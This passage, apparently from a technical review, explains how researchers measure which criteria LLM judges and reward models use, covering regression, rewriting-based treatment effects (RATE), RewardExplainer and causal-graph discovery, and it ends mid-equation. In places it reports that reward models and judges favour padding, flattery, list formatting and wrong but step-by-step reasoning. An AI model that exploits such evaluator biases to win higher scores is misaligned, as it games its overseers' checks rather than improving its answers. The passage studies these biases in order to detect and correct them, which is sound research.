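A regression can also use scores that the judge gives alongside its overall verdict. In *What makes the whole?*, Bhat and Varma tested four models with three prompts on four datasets of summaries, dialogues and essays. Regressing the overall score on the scores for individual traits gave an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.755 to 0.934. The same kind of regression in Feuer and colleagues' study left about 55% of the variation unexplained, averaged over four judges with reasoning off.

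The two results are closer than the second study's average suggests. That average is high mainly because the regression left 90% of the variance unexplained for DeepSeek-R1-32B and 60% for QwQ-32B. For GPT-4o-mini it left 26% unexplained, an R² of 0.74, which is just below the range in the first study.

The design of the second study also made a good fit harder. The judge was instructed in its prompt to reflect on how much each criterion should count for each question. A judge that did so would weight the criteria differently for a coding question and a travel question, and a regression with one set of weights for all 500 questions could not explain that difference. When the software could not extract a score from a reply, it recorded "no preference", which added more noise.

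R² also depends on the choice of texts, because it compares the unexplained variance with the total. Suppose a judge's overall score has an unexplained variance of 0.2. If the judge scores essays that range from terrible to excellent, the total variance might be 2, which gives an R² of 0.9. If it instead scores the difference between two fairly good answers, the total variance might be only 0.4, which gives an R² of 0.5 even though the unexplained variance is the same. Feuer and colleagues had judges score each answer against one from a baseline model, so a narrower spread of scores may explain part of the gap. No experiment has yet separated these explanations.

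A pure halo effect can also produce a high R², so a high R² would not show that the trait scores produce the overall score. Suppose the judge's general impression has a variance of 1 across essays. Each of four trait scores is that impression plus independent noise with a variance of 0.2, and the overall score is the impression plus independent noise with a variance of 0.1. The regression gives each trait a weight of 0.24 and has an R² of 0.87, well inside Bhat and Varma's range, although no trait influences the overall score. Such a judge would also produce the very high correlations between criteria that Feuer and colleagues found.

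Bhat and Varma tested for this by damaging one trait of a text at a time. Scores that fit together well in a regression did not necessarily respond to the damage as the regression suggested. The regression's ranking of the traits by importance also had almost nothing in common with the human ranking (the rank correlation was between −0.07 and 0.20). The structure of the rubric explained 17 times as much of the variation in fit as the choice of model did, so a good fit in these experiments reflected the rubric more than the judge.

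### Attributes missing from the regression

The two egg answers differed in several ways at once. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) describes this as a basic obstacle to inferring preferences from choices. The problem is worse when the attribute that mattered is missing from the data.

The judge in the earlier made-up example picks the more complete answer 80% of the time and ignores length. In 1,000 pairs, the longer answer is also the more complete one 750 times.

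| | Pairs | Longer answer wins | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer is more complete | 750 | 600 | 80% |
| Longer answer is less complete | 250 | 50 | 20% |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 650 | 65% |

An investigator who measured only length sees only the last row. A logistic regression on length alone gives it a weight of ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.62, which is larger than any of the three weights for Gemma-4-31B above. When completeness is added to the regression, its weight is ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 and the weight on length falls to zero, because the 0.62 was entirely the effect of completeness.

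Measuring completeness badly is almost as misleading as not measuring it. If the measurements are wrong in a random 20% of pairs, the regression gives completeness a weight of 0.65 and length a weight of 0.47. Length still helps predict the verdict because it carries information about completeness that the faulty measurements have lost. An investigator would therefore report two criteria of similar importance, even though the judge uses only completeness.

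This problem occurs in JudgeProfile, where the judges gave a consistent reading of completeness for 49.5% of pairs on average, and of verbosity for 65.4%. Completeness is therefore zero in the regression for about half of the pairs, even if the judge's verdict depended on it, and verbosity or another related attribute can receive some of its weight.

Adding more attributes can also make the weights harder to interpret. When several attributes nearly always move together, the regression has little basis for dividing the weight between them, and one can end up with almost none. This may be why depth has the smallest average weight of all 87 attributes in JudgeProfile, since the list also includes explanatory depth, breadth, detail level, elaboration and informativeness. Its small weight therefore doesn't show that depth has little effect on judges' decisions.

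An extra attribute can also hide a real effect. In the egg graph, length affects the verdict only through completeness and clarity, so a regression that includes all three will give length a weight of zero, even though changing the length could change the verdict. Movva and colleagues include the difference in word count in their regression because length-like features otherwise show up as preferences. This control is sensible if length only accompanies the qualities raters want, but if raters prefer certain features because they make an answer longer, it removes part of what the researchers are looking for. To decide what to include in the regression, researchers therefore need a view about which attributes affect which, and they can't get it from the scores and verdicts alone.

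Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not causal and suggest discovering the causal graph over the attributes as a next step. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues later took up that task.

### Matching the verdicts without matching the process

Psychologists faced a version of this problem when using regression to describe how clinicians combine information about a patient. A regression formula can predict a clinician's judgements well, but in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (1960), Paul Hoffman warned that this does not show that the clinician reasons by adding up weighted scores. The word "paramorphic" comes from mineralogy, where two minerals can have the same chemical composition but different crystal structures, as calcite and aragonite do.

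A judge might use a simple checklist that picks the more correct answer, breaks ties by completeness, and breaks any remaining ties by clarity. A weighted sum with weights of 4 on correctness, 2 on completeness and 1 on clarity gives the same verdicts, because completeness and clarity together can never outweigh correctness. The regression would suggest that clarity contributes a little to every verdict, although the judge considers it only when the answers tie on correctness and completeness.

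Cao and colleagues accept this limit and say that their weights describe a judge's behavior, not its internal computation. Their design is another reason for caution, because each judge assessed the attributes in separate calls. A judge that can identify the more empathetic answer when asked may not have compared the two on empathy when it was asked only for the better answer.

The weighted sum does not mislead someone who only wants to know which attributes affect the checklist's verdict. It would respond to any change in the three attributes just as the checklist would, so it gives the right answer about every edited pair. The regression that measured only length would mislead the same person. Its weight of 0.62 accurately summarizes 1,000 recorded verdicts, but a reader could wrongly conclude from it that padding an answer would win votes. An investigator has to change the texts to discover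 this error, and then measure the average treatment effect, which is the mean change in the verdict when one attribute changes.

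## How does rewriting a text measure the effect of one criterion?

Let R(x, y) be the number that a reward model gives to answer y to question x, and let W be an attribute that an answer either has (W = 1) or lacks (W = 0). The cheapest way to estimate what W is worth is to sort a set of answers into two groups and subtract their average rewards:

difference in means = E[R | W = 1] − E[R | W = 0]

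The average treatment effect (ATE) compares two versions of the same answer instead:

ATE = E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))]

Y(1) is the answer with the attribute, Y(0) is the answer without it, and they are otherwise identical. A dataset contains only one of them, so an investigator has to make the other.

The two formulas give different results when there is a confounder. If a reward model ignores sentiment but penalizes typos, and the negative film reviews in a dataset have more typos, the positive ones will score higher on average even though the ATE of positive sentiment is zero.

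*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) compared two Gemma judges that scored the same texts differently. Length and style were the strongest observable predictors of the size of the gap, but changing them made almost no difference to it. The researchers took the 24 texts with the most unusual gaps, cut them to about 69% of their length in one condition, and removed hedging and emphasis in another. The gap changed by 0.02 and 0.04 standard deviations, respectively, and the confidence intervals ruled out effects much above 0.2.

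Shin and Sala (2026) prove in *VoirDire* that when a panel of judges gives scores that mix two hidden quantities, such as an answer's quality and its verbosity, no number of scores can show which one is quality. In their simplest model, the two vary independently and by equal amounts, so swapping their roles leaves the distribution of scores unchanged. Pairs of originals and rewrites that differ only in verbosity can distinguish them, because subtracting one set of scores from the other cancels out quality. Shin and Sala used such pairs to reduce the influence of surface attributes on a panel's combined score, and their method was more accurate than every other method they tested on 11 of 12 datasets.

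### Rewriting the rewrite

Language models can write the missing version of an answer, but they rarely change only what the prompt asks. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) found in *RATE* that GPT-4o corrected typos even when told to change only the target attribute. If the reward then rises, the investigator can't tell whether the attribute or the corrected spelling raised it.

Their solution is to rewrite the answer twice:

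1. Take an answer and record whether it has the attribute.
2. Have a language model reverse the attribute and change nothing else.
3. Have it rewrite the result to restore the attribute's original state.
4. Score the two rewrites, and subtract the reward of the version without the attribute from the reward of the version with it.

The estimate is the average of these differences over the dataset. It doesn't use the original answer's reward, because the original is the only text the language model hasn't tidied. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

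Reber and colleagues tested the method on whether a film review starts with a vowel, an attribute that should have no effect. They added typos only to the reviews that start with a vowel. The table shows the rewards for two of these reviews.

| | Starts with a vowel, typos in 30% of words | Starts with a consonant, no added typos |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −7.6 | −5.2 |
| Rewrite | −5.6 | −5.2 |
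| Rewrite of the rewrite | −5.6 | −5.1 |
| Estimate from one rewrite | −2.0 | 0 |
| Estimate from two rewrites | 0 | −0.1 |

The left-hand review began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". The first rewrite dropped the opening "It" and corrected the spelling, and the second put "It" back. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, as if starting with a vowel lowered the score by 2 points. Both rewrites are free of typos, and the difference between their scores is zero.

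In the right-hand review, the first rewrite changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend", and the second changed that to "My ex-girlfriend". The switch from girlfriend to ex-girlfriend doesn't distort the estimate when the two rewrites are compared, because both contain it. Averaged over the two reviews, the estimate is −1.0 with one rewrite and −0.05 with two.

When a single rewrite also corrects typos, it makes the attribute look worse in answers that start with it and better in answers that start without it. If the two groups are the same size and typos are equally common in both, these errors cancel out in the average treatment effect (ATE). Real datasets are rarely so balanced, and the experiment made the imbalance as large as possible by putting typos in only one group.

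Even with perfect rewrites, the effect can depend on whether the original answer has the attribute. Cutting egg answer B to one line would remove its advice about altitude, while lengthening answer A might only add padding. Reber and colleagues therefore also estimate the effect separately for answers with and without the attribute. The ATE is the average of these two effects, weighted by group size.

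### When side effects cancel

The method relies on two assumptions. Let Z stand for features that the rewriter never touches, such as the topic, and S for features that it may change by accident, such as spelling. The first assumption is that S follows the same distribution after every rewrite, whether the rewriter was adding the attribute or removing it. The second is that S adds to the reward without interacting with anything else:

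R = g(W, Z) + h(S)

Under these assumptions, the expected difference between the two rewrites is

g(1, Z) + E[h(S)] − g(0, Z) − E[h(S)] = g(1, Z) − g(0, Z)

which is the effect of the attribute alone. Reber and colleagues present this as proof that the method can work under some conditions, and don't claim that rewriters and reward models generally meet them.

One of their examples violates the first assumption. They were measuring how positive sentiment affects the reward for answers from a dialogue dataset, and one answer listed what a degree in criminal justice "is able to" prepare a student for. The negative rewrite changed this to "unable to", and the second rewrite restored the claim. The original answer scored 0.107, the negative rewrite 0.039 and the second rewrite 0.109. The difference of 0.070 between the two rewrites is the largest among the ten examples printed for that dataset.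 But the negative rewrite also made the claim false, so its lower reward may reflect the false claim and not the tone. A second rewrite can't correct for this because the error appears in only one of the two texts being compared.

The second assumption fails in this made-up example. Suppose the rewriter turns every answer into a list, whether it is lengthening or shortening it. The reward model gives 5 points to a short answer in any format, 4 to a long one in plain paragraphs and 7 to a long one in a list. In a dataset of plain paragraphs, extra length lowers the reward by 1 point, but the method reports that length raises it by 2 because both rewrites are lists. The method measures an attribute's effect on the reward for texts that a language model has already edited, which may differ from its effect for the originals.

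Some texts also have no clear value of the attribute to reverse. When GPT-4o was asked to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes, its rewrite included "annoyingly the same size" and "frustratingly square". Reber and colleagues looked for such cases by reading samples, and they acknowledge that judging the quality of a rewrite remains subjective. Toker and colleagues built their benchmark because no one knows what the correct counterfactual for an ordinary answer looks like.

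### Two tests and the question of length

Reber and colleagues ran the vowel test on a widely used reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1. As they increased the share of misspelled words, the difference in means and the single-rewrite estimate both became more negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

For the second test they used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model, since a review's length should have little effect on whether the classifier labels it positive. They then resampled the reviews to increase the correlation between length and sentiment, until every positive review was long and every negative one short. The difference in means increased with this correlation. Both rewriting methods gave estimates near zero, but only the single-rewrite estimate drifted downward as the correlation grew.

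Another test in the appendix measured the effect of helpfulness on the scores of a different reward model, ArmoRM, while the researchers made helpful answers in the data increasingly complex. The double-rewrite estimate again changed less than the other estimate. This is weaker evidence than matching a known answer, because the estimate will be steady but wrong if the rewriter makes an answer more complex every time it makes it more helpful. The vowel test comes close to satisfying the first assumption by design, because GPT-4o corrects typos whichever way it rewrites the text. None of the tests deliberately included a side effect that depends on the direction of the rewrite.

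On real reward models, the difference in means gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues conclude that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artifact of naive measurement. One of their samples, a short answer about video game controls written without capital letters, shows how this can happen. Its reward rose from 0.117 to 0.155 when GPT-4o lengthened it, then fell only to 0.147 when GPT-4o shortened it again. The estimated effect of length is 0.038 with a single rewrite and 0.007 with the double rewrite. Most of the gain came from something other than length, probably the tidier writing.

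The result also changes how to assess a reward model that the company NCSOFT designed to remove several biases from FsfairX, including a bias toward length. If FsfairX had little length bias, the improvement is smaller than it looked. The RATE estimates suggest that NCSOFT's changes may also have made the model penalize complexity.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, applied the double-rewrite procedure to four other reward models and three LLM judges and still found some preference for length. The models chose the more verbose version 60.1% of the time and the one with more list formatting 89.5% of the time. People compared the same pairs, which helps separate bias from reasonable preference. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the formatting pairs, so people mostly shared their strong preference for lists. They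 disagreed with the majority on more than half of the pairs that differed in jargon or vagueness. The LLM judges chose the more flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

These figures don't directly contradict the RATE result. A model can score the longer text higher 60% of the time but only by a tiny margin, and the reward models had different training data. The verbose rewrites may also have added information. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' example, the rewrite of a sentence about the benefits of exercise also recommends 30 minutes a day, mentions resistance training and names a stress hormone. A judge that prefers the longer version may be rewarding that information.

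Length and substance can be almost impossible to separate, because a better answer often needs more words. In 99.3% of the original human comparisons in *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer output was also the one built to be better. *JudgmentBench* examines the role of length using new outputs with set word counts, but cautions that this may also have changed the quality of the content. A rewriter can lengthen an answer with repetition, examples or warnings, and each may affect the reward differently, so the measured effect of length is an average over whatever the rewriter added.

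### How often would any edit change the verdict?

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, argue that this problem affects every edit to a text, because an attribute can be changed only by changing particular words. Swapping a patient's gender in 919 medical cases changed DeepSeek-R1's answer 14.9% of the time, but paraphrasing one sentence changed it 14.1% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% is not by itself evidence of gender bias. They recommend comparing each targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the text. With that baseline, only 5 of 120 tests in an earlier medical study still showed a significant effect of gender or writing style. The same approach did find a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

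A model's random reactions to wording distort RATE less than they distort a count of changed verdicts. RATE averages rises and falls in the reward, so these reactions should largely cancel, whereas every verdict they flip adds to the count, whichever way it flips.

An earlier paper, *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024), uses flips to explain one comparison at a time. A language model rewrites the answers along 15 fixed attributes, and the investigator checks whether the reward model still prefers the same answer. A rewrite that reverses the preference is called a counterfactual, and one that leaves it in place is called a semifactual. If the egg judge switched to A when B became less complete, but stayed with B when B became less clear, these results together would suggest that this verdict depended on completeness. Repeating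 this over many pairs shows which attributes, when changed, most often reverse a reward model's preference.

Whether an edit flips a preference also depends on how close the two answers' scores were. An edit that lowers an answer's score by 0.5 points will reverse the preference if that answer was ahead by 0.3, but not if it was ahead by 3. An attribute can therefore have the same effect on the reward in both pairs but explain only one of the verdicts. This makes contrastive explanations more useful for disputing a particular verdict than for estimating how much a criterion counts overall. Like fixed-list regressions, they also can't reveal a criterion that is missing from the list of 15.

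### Training a model to find the criteria

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed list with a small language model trained to read two answers and state in a few words what the reward model may have preferred about the higher-scoring one, such as "Uses bullet points or labels for clarity." The paper calls these statements *mechanisms*, although they describe properties of the text, not processes inside the reward model.

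The training has two stages. First, GPT-4o writes mechanisms for 4,825 pairs of answers, and the small model learns to imitate them. At this point, its mechanisms are plausible but untested. In the second stage, the model produces several candidate mechanisms for each of 4,000 pairs, and the researchers test each candidate with two edits. ADD introduces the candidate's property into the lower-scoring answer, which should raise that answer's reward. REMOVE takes the property out of the higher-scoring answer, which should lower that answer's reward. Candidates that pass both tests become preferred examples, and an equal number of the others become rejected ones. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard way to train a model on pairs of better and worse outputs, then makes the model more likely to write mechanisms like the preferred ones.

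To keep the edits small, a language model first quotes a few short phrases that show where each answer has the property. The rewriter then makes its edits around those phrases and is told not to correct mistakes or improve the answer in general.

He and colleagues evaluated the explanations on 300 new pairs with three mechanisms each. The table gives the percentage of mechanisms that passed both tests with Qwen3-4B as the explainer.

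| Source of the explanation | FsfairX | Skywork | RM-Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attributes from contrastive explanations | 21.1% | 23.1% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 35.0% | 38.1% |
| RewardExplainer, imitation only | 32.3% | 27.1% | 38.0% |
| RewardExplainer, with feedback | 48.4% | 41.4% | 42.9% |

The feedback improved the results for all three reward models, and repeating the RM-Mistral experiment with different random seeds changed the figure by less than 2 percentage points. In another test, He and colleagues gave a language model one mechanism and both answers, and asked it to choose the answer that fitted the mechanism better. Its choice matched the reward model's preference 82% to 92% of the time with the final mechanisms from the three explainers they trained, compared with 75% to 79% with GPT-4o's mechanisms.

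An edit that moved the reward up or down at random would pass each test half the time, and both tests a quarter of the time if the results were independent. The final explainer does better, but more than half of its explanations still fail at least one test. Some advantage over GPT-4o is also expected, because He and colleagues trained the explainer on the same kind of test they used to grade it, although the grading used new pairs and a different rewriter. The comparison with contrastive explanations is less informative. GPT-4o picked three attributes from the fixed list for each pair, so the low scores reflect those picks and the list's broad wording more than the method of checking for flips.

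RewardExplainer compares each edited answer with its original, without a second rewrite to cancel side effects. Requiring a mechanism to pass both the ADD and REMOVE tests provides some protection against them. If the rewriter's general polish raises the reward, it makes ADD easier to pass but REMOVE harder. Side effects that reverse with the direction of the edit can still affect the result, as they can in RATE.

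In one example, the question was "Why can cattle fly?" and the mechanism was "Directly answers the question before providing additional context." The lower-scoring answer was muddled about whether cattle have wings. ADD put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the front, and the reward rose from 0.3 to 3.0. REMOVE moved the direct reply in the higher-scoring answer to a later sentence, and the reward fell from 7.1 to 5.8. The mechanism passed both tests, but ADD also gave a confused answer a clear and correct statement, which could account for much of the larger change in reward.

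A second example is more convincing because correctness can't explain the preference. For the equation 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, the higher-scoring answer worked through several steps to reach v = 24, and the lower-scoring one only stated v = 4. Both are wrong, since v is −1. Adding a step-by-step explanation to the short answer raised its reward by 1.3 points, and removing the steps from the long one lowered its reward by 3.6. RM-Mistral apparently rewarded the appearance of careful reasoning, even when the reasoning was wrong.

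He and colleagues also used the mechanisms to correct the reward models. They looked for mechanisms that passed both tests on pairs where the reward model disagreed with people. For RM-Mistral, these included padding, formal wording and repeating details from the user's question. They then inserted such features into rejected answers and trained the reward model to keep preferring the better answers. RM-Mistral's accuracy on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to superficial features, rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of that gain didn't require the discovered mechanisms. The mechanisms made a clearer difference on JudgeBiasBench, where accuracy rose from 69.0% to 74.5%, compared with 70.1% for ordinary data.

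### Two judges with the same effects

Even accurate estimates of each criterion's effect don't show how the criteria depend on one another. Suppose one judge rewards only completeness but treats length as a sign of it, and another rewards length and completeness separately. Edits might change their scores as follows.

| Edit | Length is a sign of completeness | Length and completeness count separately |
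|---|---|---|
| Make the answer longer | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Make it more complete at the same length | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Do both | +0.5 | +1.0 |

Measuring one attribute at a time gives the same two numbers for both judges, but the judges need different corrections. Checking completeness more carefully could stop the first judge from rewarding padding, but it would not change the second judge's separate preference for length.

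A dependency can also exist when the average effect is zero, as when the two opposite effects of length in the egg graph cancel out. Telling the rewriter to "change nothing else" doesn't prevent this, because the rewriter can keep an answer's facts the same and still change how complete the judge finds it.

To tell such judges apart, an investigator has to measure how changing one attribute affects both the verdict and the judge's reading of the other attributes. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues collect those readings from chains of rewritten texts and use them to infer the arrows of a causal graph.

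## How is a causal graph of a model's criteria built from its judgements?

Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues need two things to draw such a graph: a short list of attributes, and enough texts to see how the judge's readings of those attributes vary together. Their pipeline uses the judge to produce both. In phase 1 the model labels a set of texts, in phase 2 it names attributes that separate the labels, and in phase 3 it rewrites the texts to vary those attributes. The pipeline uses an ordinary algorithm only in phase 4, to infer the arrows.

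The researchers ran the pipeline with Gemini-2-Flash, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20b on three tasks: diagnosing a disease from a patient's description, deciding whether a film review is positive, and choosing between two answers to a Reddit question. They explain the pipeline with a toy task in which a model decides from a short text whether a papaya was tasty.

### From one papaya to a list of attributes

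The toy dataset labels the text "Today I ate a bright orange, mushy papaya" as "tasty", but the model labels it "not tasty", probably because it interprets "mushy" as overripe. In phase 1, the pipeline replaces the dataset's labels with the model's own, because the graph is meant to explain the model's labels even where they are wrong.

In phase 2, the model reads the labeled texts in batches of nine or ten, with equal numbers from each class, and proposes attributes that distinguish the classes, such as softness, color and origin. It then annotates every text by recording which classes each attribute supports in that text. With two classes, softness has four possible values, because it can support neither class, only the first, only the second, or both.

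| Value | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ∅ (the empty set) | The text does not mention softness |
| {tasty} | Softness supports "tasty" |
| {not tasty} | Softness supports "not tasty" |
| {tasty, not tasty} | The text mentions softness, but it fits both classes |

The papaya text gets {not tasty} for softness and {tasty} for color. The diagnosis task has three classes, so there are eight possible values, one for each subset of the classes. For example, a headache can support migraine and sinusitis but not influenza. When a judge compares two answers, the classes are the two answers. The values then resemble the +1, −1 and 0 in JudgeProfile, except that "absent" and "fits both" are separate values instead of a single 0.

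The value for softness depends on what the model thinks softness implies and doesn't measure how soft the fruit is. A text about a firm papaya and a text about a pleasantly soft one could both get {tasty}, so an arrow from softness to the verdict can't show which texture the model prefers. A reader has to check the texts to find out.

Every ten batches, the pipeline drops attributes that rarely help distinguish between classes. It keeps an attribute only if, in more than 1/k of the texts, the attribute supports some but not all of the k classes. The threshold is half of the texts for papayas, which have two classes, and a third for patient descriptions, which have three. For example, the pipeline drops origin if most texts don't mention where the papaya came from.

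The rule can also remove a rare criterion that decides every case in which it occurs. If a judge always rejected dangerous cooking advice, but only one pair of answers in 20 contained any, the filter would remove food safety. After the last batch, the pipeline applies the filter again to a separate set of texts and keeps at most five attributes. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues acknowledge that the list may depend on which texts shared a batch. They ran this phase only once per model and task because of the cost.

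### Growing the data by rewriting

Five attributes can combine in 1,024 ways if each has four values, and in 32,768 ways if each has eight. The 1,448 patient descriptions can cover less than 5% of the 32,768 combinations. Missing combinations limit causal discovery. For example, if every bright orange papaya in the data is also mushy, no test can separate the effect of color from the effect of softness.

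Phase 3 fills some of these gaps with chains of counterfactual texts. Each original text starts its own chain, which grows as follows:

1. Take the current text and one attribute, and pick a class at random.
2. If the attribute does not support that class, ask the model to rewrite the text so that it does. If it already supports the class, ask for a rewrite that removes the support. The other attributes should stay the same.
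3. Have the model annotate the rewrite.
4. Accept the rewrite if the chosen attribute has changed as requested and at most one or two others have changed (the researchers set this limit in advance).
5. If the rewrite fails, tell the model why and let it try again, up to five times.

In the papaya text, softness supports only "not tasty". If the random class is "tasty", the model has to make softness support it, so it writes "Today I ate a bright orange, firm papaya". The model then labels softness {tasty} and gives color the same label as before, so the pipeline accepts the text and starts the next rewrite from it. If "tasty" is drawn again for color, which already supports it, the model has to weaken that support, perhaps by making the firm papaya pale. One pass through all the attributes is a step, and each chain has 11 steps. With five attributes, an original text can produce up to 55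 new ones, and the model gives a verdict on each.

The rewrites are worth checking because models are poor at making edits that are both small and effective. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) asked models to edit an input so that their own prediction would change. On a dataset about income, the edits succeeded 97% of the time when their size was unrestricted, but only 36% when the prompt asked for the smallest possible change. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) also scores such edits on whether they change the model's prediction and how close they stay to the original. The pipeline's rewrites aim to change the model's reading of an attribute rather than its prediction, but they too must change the text enough to have that effect without changing it too much.

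The limit on other changes is not zero because attributes that depend on each other should move together. An example in the researchers' own prompt shows this. To make a patient's headache point to migraine, it adds a throbbing headache on one side of the head that gets worse with light. That also introduces light sensitivity, which all three models named as a separate attribute. Under a limit of zero, the pipeline would reject such a rewrite and lose the evidence that the two are connected. With any limit, though, it discards rewrites in which changing one attribute moves many others, which are the cases where the dependence is strongest. (In the papaya example the limit is one and there is only one other attribute, so this part of the test can't fail.)

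The test also misses changes to anything not on the list. In another of the paper's examples, the model has to remove light sensitivity from "I feel a strong headache that gets worse in the light". It writes "I feel a strong headache since this morning", which adds a time of onset. If that detail changes the diagnosis, the change will look like an effect of removing light sensitivity. RATE uses a second rewrite to cancel such side effects, but this pipeline does not.

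### How far the chains resemble Markov chain Monte Carlo

Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues call this phase "MCMC-inspired", after Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods for sampling from a distribution that is too complicated to sample directly. In the best-known version, Metropolis–Hastings, the chain is at some state x and proposes a nearby state x′. It accepts the proposal with probability

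min(1, π(x′) q(x | x′) / [π(x) q(x′ | x)])

where π is the target distribution and q(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ from x. In the long run, this rule makes the chain visit each state in proportion to its probability under π.

Like Metropolis–Hastings, the pipeline proposes small changes, accepts or rejects them, and continues from the last accepted text. But it has no target distribution π. It accepts a rewrite that did what the prompt requested, regardless of how probable the resulting text is. After a rejection, Metropolis–Hastings counts the current state again, while the pipeline adds nothing to the data. The frequency of a combination of attributes in the expanded data therefore depends on which rewrites the model managed to produce, and has no fixed relation to how often people write such texts.

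This matters more for the arrows between attributes than for the arrows into the verdict. If softness and color are the verdict's only parents, P(verdict | softness, color) is the same whatever mix of texts the chains produce. But whether softness and color appear related depends partly on that mix.

*Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2024) uses language models as components of an actual sampler to recover how the models represent concepts. The distribution of the samples is the study's result, whereas the pipeline uses its samples only as input to phase 4.

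Without a target distribution, it is also harder to know when to stop. The standard Gelman–Rubin check compares the variances of several chains run from each starting point, but the pipeline runs only one chain per text. The researchers instead use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much each new batch of texts changes the overall distribution of attribute combinations. The divergence falls anyway as the data grow, because each batch makes up a smaller share of the total. They therefore compare it with two extremes, one where every new text repeats an existing combination and one where every new text has a new combination. A curve that moves from the second extreme toward the first shows that the chains are running out of new combinations, but not that those combinations occur in realistic proportions.

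### Inferring arrows from independence

Phase 4 relies on conditional-independence tests. Two variables are independent if knowing one does not help predict the other, and conditionally independent if this is true once some other variables are fixed.

Suppose the model had also named ripeness, and take 400 made-up texts. The model calls the papaya tasty 78% of the time when softness supports "tasty" and 42% of the time when softness supports "not tasty", so softness and the verdict are related. But the model says "tasty" 90% of the time in the 200 texts where ripeness supports "tasty", and 30% of the time in the other 200. In both groups, softness makes no difference to these percentages, so ripeness screens off softness from the verdict. In real data the percentages rarely match exactly, so a test calculates a p-value, the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the one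 observed if the variables were independent.

Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes (2019), in *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*, explain how PC, one of the oldest causal discovery algorithms, turns such results into arrows. Applied to the papaya, with softness and color independent of each other, it works like this:

1. Link every pair of variables.
2. Remove the link between softness and color, because they are independent.
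3. Remove the links from softness and color to the verdict, because ripeness screens off both.
4. Softness and color are now both linked to ripeness, yet they were independent without fixing it. This only happens if ripeness is a collider, so draw softness → ripeness ← color.
5. The link between ripeness and the verdict remains. If it pointed to ripeness, softness and the verdict would be independent without fixing ripeness. They are not, so draw ripeness → verdict.

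All three arrows can be inferred from the observed verdicts, without any intervention. Observed verdicts were not enough in the earlier example of length and completeness because neither candidate graph contained a collider.

PC assumes *faithfulness*, a statistical term unrelated to faithful explanations. It means that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph, not from effects that happen to cancel. The egg judge breaks this assumption if the opposite effects of length, through completeness and through clarity, cancel out. Length then appears independent of the verdict in a test, and the rule in step 4 draws arrows backwards, from the verdict to completeness and clarity.

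The algorithm in the pipeline, which Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues call σ-CG (after "σ-connection graph", σ being the Greek letter sigma), weighs the tests against each other. Forré and Mooij (2018), in *Constraint-based Causal Discovery for Non-Linear Structural Causal Models with Cycles*, give each test the weight

λ = ln(p) − ln(α)

where p is the p-value and α is the threshold for calling two variables dependent. A positive weight is evidence for independence and a negative one is evidence for dependence. The algorithm looks for the graph that contradicts the least evidence, adding up the sizes of the weights that each graph violates.

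With α = 0.001, a test of softness and color with p = 0.4 has a weight of about 6, so a graph that connects the two gets a penalty of about 6. A test of ripeness and the verdict with p = 10⁻¹² has a weight of about −21, so a graph that leaves them unconnected gets a penalty of about 21. Strong signs of dependence therefore outweigh weak signs of independence. In the egg example, the algorithm can keep the correct arrows by overriding the one test in which the effects of length canceled out. To score its confidence in an arrow, the algorithm compares the best graph with the arrow to the best graph without it.

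This search takes a lot of computation because five attributes and a verdict allow 240 different tests and more than a billion sets of arrows. *Constraint-Based Causal Discovery using Partial Ancestral Graphs in the presence of Cycles* (Mooij and Claassen, 2020) reports that the method is limited in practice to about five to seven variables, so the pipeline's graphs are close to the largest the method can handle.

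Forré and Mooij used a test based on correlations between ranked numbers. The pipeline's values, such as {tasty}, have no natural order, so they need a different test. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues do not report which test they used or its threshold.

### Loops and σ-separation

The graphs so far had no loops, but a judge's readings might well affect each other in both directions. For example, an answer may seem more complete because it seems clear, and vice versa. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues chose σ-CG because they could not rule out such loops and because it works with variables that take a few distinct values.

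Loops complicate the link between a graph and the independences in the data. In a graph without loops, a rule called *d-separation* gives these independences. It treats each path between two variables as a possible route for dependence, and fixing a variable on the path blocks it unless that variable is a collider. In a ring of four attributes, A → B → C → D → A, one path from A to C goes through B and the other goes through D. According to d-separation, fixing B and D blocks both paths, so A and C should become independent.

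Forré and Mooij show that this can fail. In their example, each variable is a curved function f of the one before it plus an independent disturbance, so that B = f(A) + e. The probability density of the four values together is then

p(a − f(d)) × p(b − f(a)) × p(c − f(b)) × p(d − f(c)) × |1 − f′(a) f′(b) f′(c) f′(d)|

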